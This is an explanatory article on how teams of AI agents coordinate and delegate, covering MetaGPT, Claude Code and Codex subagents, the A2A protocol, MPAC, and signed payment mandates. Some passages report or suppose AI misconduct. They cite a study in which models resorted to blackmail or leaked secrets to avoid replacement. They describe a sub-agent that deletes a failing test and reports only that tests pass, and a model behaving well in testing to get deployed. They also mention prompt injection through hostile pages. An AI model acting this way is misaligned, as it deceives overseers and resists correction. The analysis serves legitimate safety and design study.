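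Hong and colleagues print the documents from one job, in which the user asked for a drawing program. The requirements document instead describes a colour meter, which shows the colour values of the point under the mouse. The architect designed a colour meter and, under the heading for anything unclear, wrote that the requirement was clear. The engineer wrote a colour picker, and the tester checked that it started out black. Yet the example ends with a picture of a working drawing program, so the printed documents may come from two different runs. Even so, they show a weakness of the fixed order. If the product manager misreads the request, every later agent can do its job correctly and the team can still build the wrong thing.

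*Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) ran the original MetaGPT code for comparison and describes a similar problem. The agents put files where the architect's design specified, which was not always where the task required them.

### Worker agents in current products

Commercial coding agents now start helper agents when a job needs them. Anthropic's Claude Code does this in two ways. In the simpler one, a main agent gives a sub-task to a "subagent", which works separately and reports back. In the other, a lead agent starts several "teammates" that can also write to each other. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* still described this second version as experimental in autumn 2026.

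In one of Anthropic's examples for agent teams, users complain that an app closes after one message when it should stay connected. The developer asks for five teammates, each with a different theory of the cause, and tells them to try to disprove one another's theories. The lead agent starts the five and gives each a name and an opening instruction. They load the project's standing instructions but don't see the lead's earlier conversation with the developer. The lead puts tasks on a shared list, and a teammate that finishes one can claim the next. A file lock stops two teammates from claiming the same task. The agents exchange messages through mailbox files on the developer's computer. At the end, the team records whichever theory has survived.

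The five agents argue against each other, but the developer handed out the theories, so this is assigned competition.

Teammates start with the lead's permissions, except for one mode. When a teammate needs approval for an action, the request appears in the lead's window for the developer to answer. The developer can also open any teammate's transcript, send it new instructions or stop it with a single key.

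The lead is mostly a coordinator and has much less authority than the developer, who supervises the team. The lead can ask a teammate to shut down, but the teammate may refuse and explain why. If a teammate submits a plan for approval, the software approves it in the lead's name without the lead reviewing it, although the teammate's later edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. A message from one agent never counts as the developer's consent, and a teammate that was refused permission can't get around the refusal by passing the action to another.

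Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a similar design. OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that workers inherit the user's restrictions on what the agent may access, that their approval requests go to the user, and that the user can inspect, redirect or stop them. By default, at most six agent threads can be open at once, and workers can't start workers of their own. When OpenAI made the feature generally available in March 2026, the programmer Simon Willison, in *Use subagents and custom agents in Codex*, called it very similar to Claude Code's.

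### What single ownership supplies

Because one operator owns all the agents in each of these products, several questions were already settled for the engineers. Anthropic, for example, had to write the software that passes permissions from the lead agent to its teammates, but it did not have to decide whose permissions should apply.

| What one owner supplies | In MetaGPT | In a Claude Code team | What can still go wrong |
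|---|---|---|---|
| One goal | The user's request | The developer's instruction to the lead | An agent misreads it |
| One record | A shared message pool, with logs on screen | A shared task list and transcripts the developer can open | Nobody reads it |
| Common credentials | The program runs on the user's computer | Teammates start with the lead's permissions | One agent's mistake can reach everything the lead could |
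| Power to stop agents | The user can stop a run, but interrupting a single agent is hard | The developer can stop any teammate | A teammate may first finish what it is doing |
| Someone to settle disputes | The user | The developer, or the employer above them | The agents never raise the dispute |

The employer appears in the last row because a company's administrators can set rules for Claude Code that employees can't override. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an administrator's definition of a subagent takes precedence over a developer's definition with the same name.

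Hong and colleagues were already looking beyond teams run by one operator in 2023. An appendix to their MetaGPT paper describes AgentStore, a platform where agents list services with prices for other agents to buy, and where individual developers can help build new agents. They expected all of these agents to follow MetaGPT's protocols, which would solve the problem of communication. But a common protocol would not let a buyer read or stop an agent that somebody else runs.

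### Why teams with one owner fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied how such teams fail, using traces (full written records of agents' messages and actions) from seven popular frameworks, including MetaGPT. Six experts read 150 traces without a preset list of faults, described what they saw, and refined their definitions until they could apply them consistently. Their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and a language model then applied this list to 1,642 traces.

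| Group | Share of failures | Most common kinds | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%) | Forgetting the conversation, stepping outside the role |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%) | Restarting the conversation, ignoring another agent's input, withholding information |
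| Task verification | 23.5% | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), finishing too early (6.2%) | |

These figures differ from the 37% that La Malfa and colleagues cited for misalignment. Cemri and colleagues give 36.9% for a smaller set of 210 traces, while the table covers the full set.

Cemri and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean breakdowns in coordination, whereas in AI safety it usually means that a system has aims its makers don't want. One party ran all the agents in every system they studied, so none of these failures came from a conflict between owners. Withholding information, the kind that sounds most like bad faith, made up only 0.85% of failures, and an agent can withhold something because it didn't realise another agent needed it.

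The owner could also fix many of the failures. In one team, rewriting the instructions raised the success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and reorganising the workflow raised it by 15.6. An owner can make changes like these quickly because they can edit every agent's instructions.

The exact shares deserve less weight than the list of failures, because the shares depend on which frameworks and tasks the researchers chose and on labels that a model assigned. Newer models may also repeat themselves less, or stop at the right point more often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds the criticism that a developer can't tell from a team's design alone which of the 14 failures the team is likely to show. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) offers a newer classification, but warns that its categories also reflect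 the data, models and team designs they came from.

A single agent may often be the better choice. Cemri and colleagues note that teams often perform only slightly better than single agents on popular benchmarks, and the 2026 paper on coordination cites a finding that single agents with the same tools often match or beat teams at much lower cost. Anthropic recommends a single session or subagents over a team when the work is sequential or several agents would edit the same file.

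The study shows that teams often fail even without rivalry between principals. The failure rate of a marketplace of strangers' agents alone is therefore weak evidence of the effect of separate ownership, because some of those failures would also have happened inside one company. Measuring that effect requires comparing failures between agents with different principals, which Salesforce researchers have studied separately, with failures in a team that has one principal.

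### Whether one owner means aligned agents

*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, a position paper by Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, argues that agents with one owner can still have different goals. In economics, a principal-agent problem arises when one party delegates work to another who knows more about how the work is going and may want something different. The paper applies this idea to a supervisor agent and its sub-agents.

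The argument requires both an information gap and a conflict of aims. The gap is said to arise because sub-agents receive their own instructions, tools and data, which the supervisor doesn't automatically see. To see everything, the supervisor would have to read every tool call, document and line of reasoning from every sub-agent, which would leave little point in delegating. A supervising model can also read only a limited amount at once, tends to lose track of details in long texts, and can't interpret another model's internal calculations, so on this argument it will always miss something relevant.

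In Claude Code, for example, a subagent can read dozens of files, but only its final message goes back to the main agent. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* presents this as an advantage because it keeps the main conversation short. The main agent may then summarise the subagent's message again for the user.

An information gap makes two familiar problems possible. Moral hazard is hidden action after delegation, as when a sub-agent skips the tests but reports that it ran them. Adverse selection is hidden information about the agent before delegation, as when a model behaves well during testing in order to be deployed. Rauba and colleagues illustrate moral hazard with a miner whose effort the employer can't see. A miner who works hard has a two-thirds chance of finding $2,000 of gold and otherwise finds $500. Shirking lowers the chance of the larger find to one third. On a fixed wage the miner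 shirks, and the employer can expect $1,000 of gold. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make hard work worthwhile. The employer then expects $1,500 of gold and pays an average bonus of about $67, leaving $1,433.

The remedy works because the miner wants money, but it is less clear what would motivate a sub-agent. Rauba and colleagues reply that the assumption of a self-interested actor suits models better than people, because developers train models to optimise an objective. But training is usually over by the time the sub-agent starts work, and a bonus paid then has no obvious effect on it. The owner of a closed team can act more directly, for example by changing the instructions, testing the output or using another model.

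There is much less evidence for the second condition, conflicting aims. Rauba and colleagues report no experiment of their own and rely mainly on studies of models that deceive people. Their main example is a 2025 study by Lynch and colleagues, in which models from every developer tested sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets in simulated companies when that was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. According to Rauba and colleagues, the study found that this behaviour disappeared only when the model faced neither a conflict of goals nor a threat. A subagent that searches a codebase for ten minutes normally faces neither. Rauba and colleagues call the case of a model supervising other models "forward-looking".

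The aims of a supervisor and a sub-agent can also differ in a more ordinary way. Suppose a supervisor tells a sub-agent to make all the tests pass, and the sub-agent deletes the test that fails. The sub-agent did what it was told and had no secret ambition, but the supervisor wanted working code. If the sub-agent reports only that all tests pass, the supervisor won't find out about the deletion. This fits the paper's framework without assuming self-preservation, and it seems the more likely problem in a coding team today.

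The 0.85% figure for withheld information is inconclusive. Cemri and colleagues looked for visible breakdowns, so a sub-agent that misled its supervisor undetected might leave a trace that looked like a success.

Although one user owns all the agents, Anthropic's Claude Code scans a subagent's final message for text that resembles instructions or the software's own control markers before the main agent reads it. In one mode, it also treats any claim of approval relayed by another agent as untrusted. This is probably because a subagent may have read a hostile web page or file, which could let an outsider influence the team through an agent the user owns.

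Common ownership therefore gives the owner authority over the agents but does not guarantee that they behave well. Because the owner has all the transcripts, a researcher could test their behaviour by giving sub-agents a conflicting goal in an ordinary coding job and measuring how often their reports differ from what they did.

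## The Agent2Agent protocol and agents from different organisations

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is a published standard for how agents find each other, pass on jobs and return results. A furniture shop that hands a delivery job to a haulage firm's agent needs an agreed way to do this, because the two firms' agents may run on different models and software. The shop also cannot read the haulage agent's transcript, rewrite its instructions or stop it, as the owner of a closed coding team can with every agent in the team.

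Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, in June 2025. In August 2026 the protocol moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which is part of the Linux Foundation and also looks after the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting an agent to tools and data. The move did not change who owns the specification (Trent, 2026, *Protocols Are Converging. Identity Is Not*). In November 2026 the stable version was 1.0.1, and version 1.1 was a release candidate (Rijo, 2026, *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*). A2A is a standard that each company implements on its own computers, like the rules for email, and nobody runs it as a central service.

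### One exchange, step by step

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines two roles. The client requests work on behalf of a user or another system, and the remote agent does it. In this invented exchange, the furniture shop's agent is the client and the haulier's is the remote agent.

1. The shop's agent fetches the haulier's agent card, a file that the haulier publishes at a standard location on its website. The card gives the agent's name, a description, the addresses where it accepts messages, the ways to log in and a list of skills. The haulier lists two skills, quoting for a delivery and delivering furniture.
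2. The shop's agent logs in by a method on the card. A2A supports five existing methods, including API keys, which here would be a secret string that the haulier issues to each customer. Once logged in, the shop's agent may be able to fetch a fuller card, for example with skills that only account holders can use.
3. The shop's agent sends a message asking for 40 chairs to arrive on Friday, with the addresses attached as structured data.
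4. The haulier's agent could reply with a single message, but this job will take a while, so it creates a task with its own ID. The task's status is "submitted" and then "working".
5. The haulier's agent needs to know whether the shop has a loading dock, so it changes the status to "input required". The task pauses until the shop's agent answers. The two agents could haggle over the price in the same way.
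6. During the job, the shop's agent can ask for the status from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or give an address to which the haulier's agent sends them.
7. When the chairs arrive, the haulier's agent changes the status to "completed" and attaches an artifact, A2A's term for the output of a task. Here the artifact is a delivery note.

A task can also end as "failed", "canceled" or "rejected". A remote agent can reject a task at the start, or later if it decides that it can't or won't continue.

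The shop's agent sees only the card, the messages, the status and the artifact. Under this principle, which the specification calls opaque execution, agents can work together without sharing their reasoning, plans or tools. This suits the haulier, which would not want customers to read its agent's instructions on how low a price to accept. But the shop lacks the oversight that the owner of a coding team has.

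A2A can serve both closed and open systems with the same messages. Whether a system is open depends mostly on how clients get the card and the login. Besides the standard location on a website, A2A Protocol's *Agent Discovery* describes registries that list many agents, and direct configuration, in which a developer gives the client the card. The system is closed if the haulier tells three regular customers about its agent and issues their keys by hand, and open if it publishes the card and gives a key to anyone who signs up.

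### What the two firms still have to settle

The haulier writes its own card, so the shop has only the haulier's word that its agent can do what the card lists. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", meaning things the agent is likely to succeed at. A card may carry a digital signature, which can show that the holder of the haulier's key approved the card and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the card is accurate.

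Logging in establishes which account is calling, and the haulier's system must refuse anything that account has no permission to do. But the haulier can't tell from those permissions whether the shop has allowed its own agent to spend $900 on a delivery. The two firms could attach a spending limit, either in a message's free-form field for extra data or through an extension to the protocol, but they would first have to agree on what it means and how to check it. Kevin Paige, a security chief quoted in CBINEWS's *只有MCP和A2A，撑不起10万级AI智能体群* (2026), compares A2A and MCP to a dial tone, because neither determines who has the right to make the call. If a task needs further credentials partway through, its status changes to "authentication required", and the client has to obtain them outside the protocol.

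This gap can cause trouble even under one owner. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* describes an assistant that the cloud data company Eon built from several agents. When three of them had to run as separate programs, Eon connected them through A2A. The team found that the protocol did not pass on the identity of the person asking, or enough about an answer's sources for a second person to check it, though they would still choose A2A. Eon controlled both ends, so it could add what was missing, but separate firms would have to negotiate a solution.

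Suppose that six of the 40 chairs arrive broken after the haulier's agent has marked the task as completed. A completed task accepts no more messages, and A2A has no status for a disputed one. The shop's agent can open a new task in the same conversation, but the haulier's agent may reject it. The original task's history may not help either, because the haulier's agent decides which messages to keep in it. The specification advises against relying on messages for critical information. If the haulier's agent said in a message that the price included insurance, the shop may need its own copy to show this.

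If something goes wrong, the shop's agent can ask the remote agent to cancel the job. The remote agent will try, but the specification does not guarantee success.

Cards, tasks, messages and artifacts have no standard field for price, insurance or who bears a loss. The firms' contract and the law have to settle liability, much as they would if two employees had arranged the delivery by email. That may be enough for firms that already have a contract, but a newly registered stranger has only the terms they accepted when they signed up, if there were any.

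### Whether A2A assumes a single principal

Qian and colleagues, who proposed the MPAC protocol, call A2A "single-principal by design". They describe a coordinating agent that delegates tasks to workers under its authority, with one party owning and trusting every agent involved. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes the same protocol as peer-to-peer delegation. Rijo describes a possible use in advertising, where an agency's buying agent reads the cards of publishers' selling agents and opens tasks with them, and the two sides have opposing interests in the price.

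The specification does not support the claim about ownership. Its stated purpose is communication between "independent, potentially opaque AI agent systems", which different vendors may have built. Having several vendors does not establish that there are several principals, since one company can buy agents from five vendors and be the only principal. The rules for the remote agent are better evidence, because they do not depend on the client owning it. The remote agent may refuse a task, may keep its workings private, and answers to whoever runs it. The shop and the haulier form a multi-principal system by Qian and colleagues' definition, because neither has authority over the other's agent.

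Qian and colleagues are right in the narrower sense that A2A has no standard way to record that two parties want incompatible things, or to determine who may decide between them. Every A2A task has a client that asks for work and an agent that does it, and the protocol labels the client's messages "user" even if the client is another firm's agent. Two agents could still exchange offers by taking turns as client.

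Suppose Alice and Bob, the engineers whose agents change the same login code, both have their agents send requests to a third agent that edits the code. Under the specification, the third agent may list for each client only the tasks that client has permission to see. This is ordinary confidentiality when the clients are two customers of one haulier, but it can hide from colleagues like Alice and Bob that their plans overlap.

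Conflicts between agents that change the same thing come from shared work more than from separate ownership. Claude Code's teams belong to one developer and still need a file lock. A2A lets agents with different principals deal with each other, but it doesn't coordinate agents that change the same thing, whoever owns them.

### Use between organisations

The specification can't show how companies use A2A, and the public figures mostly measure support. According to A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026), more than 150 organisations back the protocol, and it runs in production in supply chains, financial services and mobile platforms. The announcement doesn't include the number of tasks or users. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) had 305 members in October, but it hosts several other projects, so some members may have joined for one of those.

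ServiceNow, Salesforce, Atlassian and SAP use A2A to connect workflows across their products. The connected agents come from different vendors but often act for the same principal. For example, if a manufacturer's Salesforce agent passes an order to its SAP agent, both act for the manufacturer.

*A2A Agent Cards Across the API Economy*, a catalogue by the site APIs.io, comes closer to measuring independent use. It found 421 providers that publish an agent card, and APIs.io judged 258 of the cards to be valid. The second number is doubtful, because APIs.io says it tests against version 1.0 but counts `supportedInterfaces`, a field that version 1.0 requires, as an error. Of the first 14 valid cards listed, ten declare version 0.3. The test seems to suit the older version better, so some of the cards that failed may be correct.

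Many of these providers sell to anyone's agent. One offers French and European company data for a fee per request, and another sells phone numbers for receiving verification texts. They clearly hope for customers with other principals, but the catalogue counts only sellers. By contrast, Lane (2026), in *OpenSea Ships An A2A Card That Points At Real Work*, found that most companies in a series of reviews published a card with only one generic skill, which directed agents to the documentation. OpenSea, a marketplace for digital collectibles, was an exception.

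None of these figures measures how many tasks pass between organisations. In the use that the sources describe in most detail, at Eon, the agents had one owner. Perhaps use between organisations is still rare, or perhaps companies see no reason to publish their traffic. The most useful number would be the share of A2A tasks in which the client and the remote agent belong to different organisations. Google, Amazon and Microsoft might be able to estimate it, because they have built A2A support into their cloud services.

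### MPAC's rules for shared work

MPAC, short for Multi-Principal Agent Coordination Protocol, addresses the case of Alice and Bob. Every agent in a session registers with a program called the coordinator. Under the stricter of MPAC's profiles, an agent must announce its intention before it changes anything. The announcement includes the agent's goal, the files or other resources the agent will touch, a priority and an expiry time.

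The coordinator compares the announcements. If two overlap, it creates a conflict report with an ID, a category, a severity and the names of those involved. Each agent replies that it has seen, accepts or disputes the report. If the dispute continues, an agent can escalate it to an arbiter. If nobody decides in time, the coordinator freezes the contested files. Only certain parties may settle a conflict, and an agent can't become an arbiter just by asking. For designated kinds of conflict, the protocol must also provide a way to reach a human who can overrule the agents.

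Qian and colleagues ran the Alice and Bob case with two agents based on Claude. The coordinator reported the overlap, Alice's agent argued that a security fix should go first, and Bob's agent agreed to wait. Bob's agent then submitted changes based on the old files. Each submission includes a digital fingerprint of the files the agent started from, so the coordinator detected the mismatch and rejected the submission. Bob's agent fetched Alice's version and redid its changes.

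The relatives' agents also compromised on their holiday, choosing a boutique hotel for day two and camping for day three. They then submitted the itinerary as one unit, so the coordinator would accept either all of it or none.

These runs show that the mechanism works when agents are willing to compromise. The researchers wrote every side's instructions, so the agents competed because they were told to. Bob's agent also lost nothing by waiting. A rival firm's agent might mark every plan as urgent. Rivals may also refuse to announce their plans, which A2A lets them keep private.

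MPAC also needs someone to run the coordinator, which puts all changes in order and enforces the rules. In a test with two people on different machines, one side ran it. Alice and Bob would probably accept that, but two competing firms would want a neutral operator, and MPAC leaves it to them to decide whom to trust. The escalation run did little to test human authority, because the arbiter was another Claude agent.

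Qian and colleagues' 66 adversarial tests are better evidence about uncooperative agents. They include messages from unregistered agents and attempts to settle a conflict without permission or get around a freeze by leaving out an optional field. Because the tests cover only attempts to break the protocol's rules, they can't show what happens when an agent follows the rules but lies about its plans.

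The main result comes from a speed test in which three agents reviewed a code change affecting three connected parts of a program, once under MPAC and once in a "traditional" process.

| Time in seconds | Traditional process | MPAC |
|---|---|---|
| Total time from start to finish | 131.76 | 27.38 |
| Model decision time, summed over the agents | 63.11 | 57.13 |
| Coordination time, summed over the agents | 68.65 | 3.02 |

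Coordination time (waiting for others, back-and-forth questions and redoing work) fell by about 96%, and the whole job finished 4.8 times faster. But in the traditional process the agents worked one after another, a human mediated between them, and conflicts were found only after the work was done. MPAC's agents worked in parallel, so the comparison changes both how the agents coordinate and whether they work at the same time.

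The table shows roughly how much this matters. The three agents spent 63.11 seconds on decisions in the traditional process. If they had split that work evenly and done it in parallel with no protocol, they could have finished their reviews in about 21 seconds, less than the 27.38 seconds MPAC took. They might then have needed more time to repair conflicts, which the benchmark didn't measure. A fairer baseline would let the agents work in parallel with a shared task list and a file lock, as Claude Code's teams do, and would include the time for repairs. Qian and colleagues also ran each process only once, so the measured difference could change on a second run.

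### Proving who an agent is

MPAC does not specify how an agent proves its identity, and the A2A card is the operator's own description of the agent. Several groups have proposed ways to make these claims easier to check.

InterSAGE, by Zou and colleagues, gives each agent an identity card that binds together its developer, its code package, its operator and the setting in which it runs, with a separate signature for each. If a software company wrote the haulier's agent, the shop could check who wrote it, whether the code is what the company released, and whether the haulier is running it. Someone who broke into the haulier's server could not pass off altered code as the software company's.

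InterSAGE treats skills similarly. The distributor of a skill signs a credential for one particular agent, so another agent can't copy it. The developer sets the agent's maximum permissions, which the operator can narrow but not widen. The agent's actions go into a signed log, which is supposed to stop its operator from denying them later.

The signed credentials show who vouches for a claim, but the signer can still be wrong. The log depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, and the operator usually controls the computer the kernel runs on. More important for the question of ownership, none of the four bound items is the principal. For the agent that chases the baker's unpaid invoices, the card would list the bookkeeping firm as the operator, and the baker would not appear.

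InterSAGE is also still a design, and Zou and colleagues leave proofs, speed tests and experience from real use to later papers. They moved away from the blockchain in their previous system because of the delays, the fees and the need for all participants to share one ledger.

A2A sets no standard interface for registries that list agents, so a client may need separate code for each one. The *ARD Specification* (Agentic Resource Discovery) defines a common way to search listings of agents, tools and other services, since there may be more listings than a model can read at once. It also includes rules for tying a listing to its publisher and verifying it.

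| Proposal | Who describes the agent | What a client can check | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | The agent's operator | The card's signature, if it has one | Stable standard |
| Agentic Resource Discovery | The publisher of the listing | Who published the listing | Proposal |
| InterSAGE | The developer, the operator and the distributors of its skills | The developer, code, operator, setting and source of each skill | Design without published tests |

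Agent Community's *The Emerging Agent Discovery Stack* notes that most work in this area consists of drafts. One draft internet standard, *AI Agent Discovery* (2026), distinguishes discovery before a task from discovery during one, which affects who does the vetting. If a shop chooses its haulier beforehand, an employee can check references and sign a contract. But if the shop's agent finds during a task that it needs a customs broker, and no employee is available, it has to judge an unfamiliar broker's card by itself unless the shop has set rules for that. A verified identity would help, although it would not by itself stop one operator from obtaining many.

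Identity is harder to trace when the hired agent hires another agent. Trent asks whose credentials the last system in a chain receives. If the haulier's agent passes the chairs to a subcontractor's agent and logs in as the haulier, the subcontractor can verify the haulier's identity but has no proof that the shop agreed to the job.

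## A purchase made through a chain of agents with different owners

In sub-delegation, an agent passes part of its task and authority to another agent, possibly one with a different owner. An ordinary hotel booking can involve several such hand-offs. Suppose a traveller wants a refundable room in Lisbon for four nights and lets a personal agent spend up to $800, including the ride from the airport. The personal agent engages a travel firm's agent, which engages the agent of a hotel wholesaler, a company that buys rooms in bulk and resells them to travel firms.

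If all goes well, the authority shrinks at each step. The personal agent sets aside $50 for the ride and gives the travel firm's agent a limit of $750. The travel firm charges a $50 fee, so its agent looks for a room at $700 or less. The wholesaler's agent offers one for $680, and the traveller spends $780 in all.

Now suppose one agent leaves out the limit when it passes on the job, and the wholesaler's agent books a non-refundable room for $1,050. That is $350 more than the travel firm's agent was supposed to spend. Who bears the extra cost depends on which agent left out the limit.

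| Hand-off | Limit that should pass | Who owes what to whom | What the recipient can check | Who is likely to bear the $350 if the limit disappears here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to personal agent | $800 | The company that runs the agent owes the traveller what its terms promise | Everything, because it can ask the traveller | The traveller, unless the terms or consumer law make the company pay |
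| Personal agent to travel firm's agent | $750 | The travel firm owes the traveller a booking that follows the instructions it received | Which account sent the request, but not what the traveller said | The traveller, who may have a claim against the company that runs the personal agent |
| Travel firm's agent to wholesaler's agent | $700 | The wholesaler owes the travel firm what their contract requires | The travel firm's account and credit, but not the traveller's limit | The travel firm, which knew the limit |

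If the wholesaler's agent receives the $700 limit and ignores it, the wholesaler should pay. These are only starting points, since contracts can shift the loss. The loss can also be larger than $350, because if the travel firm exceeded its instructions, the traveller could reject the room and leave the firm with a $1,050 bill.

A travel firm that knows the traveller will pay up to $750 has a reason to quote $750, so the personal agent has some reason to hide the spending limit that protects its principal. A coding team's lead agent can tell its workers the budget without this worry.

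### How errors add up over hand-offs

The chain has three hand-offs, counting the traveller's own instruction. If each hand-off preserves a given limit with probability *p*, and errors are independent, the limit survives the whole chain with probability *p*³. A booking usually has several limits. With five (price, dates, district, number of guests and refundability), all of them survive with probability *p*¹⁵. The following figures use invented values of *p*.

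| Chance that one limit survives one hand-off | The price limit survives all three | All five limits survive all three |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 97.0% | 86.0% |
| 98% | 94.1% | 73.9% |
| 95% | 85.7% | 46.3% |

At 98%, about one booking in 17 loses its price limit. If each of those costs someone $350, the average loss is about $21 per booking. Letting each recipient compare its instructions with a signed original would cut that loss to about $2 if it caught nine errors in ten. The check would then be worth having if it cost less than about $18 per booking.

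Real errors are unlikely to be independent. If they cluster in the same confusing requests, fewer bookings go wrong, but those that do may lose several limits at once. The rates used here are made up, but Salesforce researchers have observed agents dropping or altering delegated limits.

### Signed mandates for payments

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to let agents pay on people's behalf. It has since given the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards, whose working groups are continuing the work. In the current version, described in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, agents get their authority from mandates, which are digitally signed statements of what an agent may buy and how it may pay. An "open" mandate sets conditions for a purchase before anyone has chosen it, and a "closed" mandate approves one exact purchase.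 These terms are unrelated to who may join a system.

For the Lisbon trip, the protocol would work as follows.

1. The personal agent drafts two open mandates for the room. The checkout mandate describes the purchase, here a refundable room in Lisbon on certain dates. The payment mandate names a card and a budget of $750.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, shows both to the traveller, who approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The signed mandates contain the personal agent's public key, which ties them to that agent.
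3. The personal agent and the travel firm's agent agree on a stay. The travel firm signs a checkout that lists the room and the price.
4. The personal agent signs closed mandates for that checkout. Each contains a hash of the checkout, a short fingerprint that would change if anybody altered the price or the dates.
5. The credential provider, the company that supplies the traveller's payment details, compares the closed payment mandate with the open one. It releases a payment token only if the purchase is within the budget. The travel firm makes a similar comparison with the checkout mandates.
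6. The travel firm and its payment processor send back signed receipts.

Ordinary program code must make all these comparisons, because the designers treat an agent as "a potential attacker". A checkout for $1,100, the overpriced room plus the fee, would therefore fail at step 5 however persuasive the travel firm's agent had been. The budget is in the payment mandate, which goes to the credential provider, the card network and the seller's payment processor. The travel firm's agent does not need to see the budget, so the personal agent can ask for quotes and turn down any above $750 without disclosing that limit.

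An open mandate is meant for one purchase, so the traveller would sign a separate one for the $50 ride. A shopping agent may present another mandate only after it receives a rejection for the last one. Otherwise, it could use a $750 mandate to approve two $700 rooms. Since this rule relies on the shopping agent to comply, the credential provider would be wise to keep its own list of used mandates.

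AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes an agent that is allowed to buy two concert tickets for up to $1,000 while its user is away. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports another of Google's examples, in which a traveller sets a budget, lets an agent coordinate flights and hotels, and approves both bookings at once. In both examples, one agent deals directly with the sellers.

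Version 0.2 does not cover longer chains, although its designers think one shopping agent could in principle pass a mandate to another. The wholesaler's agent would therefore receive an ordinary order from the travel firm, with no proof of what the traveller allowed. This matters less if the travel firm buys the room itself and resells it, because the traveller's card is safe and the firm pays for a mistake that it could have prevented. But if the travel firm's agent must pay the wholesaler with the traveller's card, it has no standard way to receive a smaller mandate of its own. It could instead get a signed checkout from the wholesaler and send it to the personal agent for approval, if that agent is available.

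The mandates and receipts also serve as evidence if the traveller disputes the charge. The parties can check that the hashes match and establish what each of them approved. The designers leave it to others to decide how banks and card networks should use this evidence. The evidence also has a gap at the start of the chain, because the personal agent drafts the mandate. If the agent writes $8,000 by mistake and the traveller signs without reading it, the signature still shows that the traveller approved that amount.

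### Authority that can only narrow

Agents also need authority for things other than payments, such as changing a booking or using a loyalty account. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind "sign in with Google" buttons. One digital token would identify the user, another would identify the agent, and a third, the delegation token, would link the two and state what the agent may do. The travel firm could check all three before acting on the personal agent's request. The paper also proposes translating a person's plain-language instructions into precise access rules that somebody can review. As with AP2's mandates, errors in that translation would carry over into the rules.

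Zou and colleagues, who designed the InterSAGE identity scheme, argue that extending OAuth is not enough. OAuth usually lets a person give an application access to an account held by a third party. When two agents deal with each other, neither is a person, and each needs to check the other. Existing extensions also identify only the application, while an InterSAGE identity card covers more.

Several designs require that authority never widen along a chain. The spending limits *C*₁, *C*₂ and *C*₃ at successive steps must satisfy *C*₁ ≥ *C*₂ ≥ *C*₃, as $800, $750 and $700 do. For permissions that are not numbers, each agent's permissions must be a subset of those of the agent before it, so an agent that may book hotels but not flights cannot give another agent permission to book flights.

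A type of token called a macaroon shows how software can enforce this. Suppose the traveller's digital wallet has a secret key *k* and a function *H* that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The wallet and the agents compute a chain of codes:

*s*₁ = *H*(*k*, "hotel, up to $800")

*s*₂ = *H*(*s*₁, "up to $750")

*s*₃ = *H*(*s*₂, "up to $700")

The wallet gives *s*₁ to the personal agent, which adds a condition and sends the travel firm's agent only *s*₂ and the list of conditions. The travel firm's agent can add another condition and compute *s*₃. It cannot remove the $750 limit, because that would require *s*₁, which cannot be recovered from *s*₂. When a payment request arrives, the wallet recomputes the chain from *k* and enforces every condition on the list. A wholesaler without *k* cannot do this, but related designs use public-key signatures that anyone can check.

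Zou and colleagues include the limits in an agent's signed credentials for a similar reason. If a policy program alone decided each request as it arrived, one wrong setting could silently widen what an agent may do.

Narrowing does not limit total spending, however. The personal agent could give two travel firms a $750 token each, and both tokens would be valid even though together they allow $1,500. Some component has to keep a running total, most obviously the wallet. The rule also can't stop the travel firm's agent from ignoring the token and ordering the room on the firm's own account.

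If the traveller cancels the trip, every agent that holds part of the authority must also learn that it has been revoked. Zou and colleagues list the lack of "cascading revocation" among the reasons why long delegation chains are open to abuse. The simplest remedy is to make authority expire quickly. AP2's designers recommend the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its job, though that could still be weeks if the agent is waiting for a price to fall. Alternatively, each recipient can ask the issuer whether the authority is still valid, but this works only while the issuer is reachable. Neither method can undo a non-refundable booking that the wholesaler has already confirmed.

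### Proposals for managing the whole chain

Signed limits control what an agent may do, but not whether it does the job well. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats delegation as a series of decisions about who should do a task, with what authority, and who answers for the result. Its framework applies to both people and AI agents.

One proposal is to delegate a task only if someone can check the result. If the result is too vague or takes too much work to check, the agent should split the task further until it can check the parts. Price, dates and refundability are easy to check. Quietness is harder, so the personal agent might replace a request for a quiet room with one for a room that faces away from the street, which is easier to check but isn't quite what the traveller wanted.

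They also propose that responsibility should run back along the chain. The travel firm's agent would check the wholesaler's work and sign a statement that it had done so, and the personal agent would check that statement without having to inspect the wholesaler. To limit each agent's authority, they suggest tokens like the macaroon above, which an agent can restrict further before passing them on.

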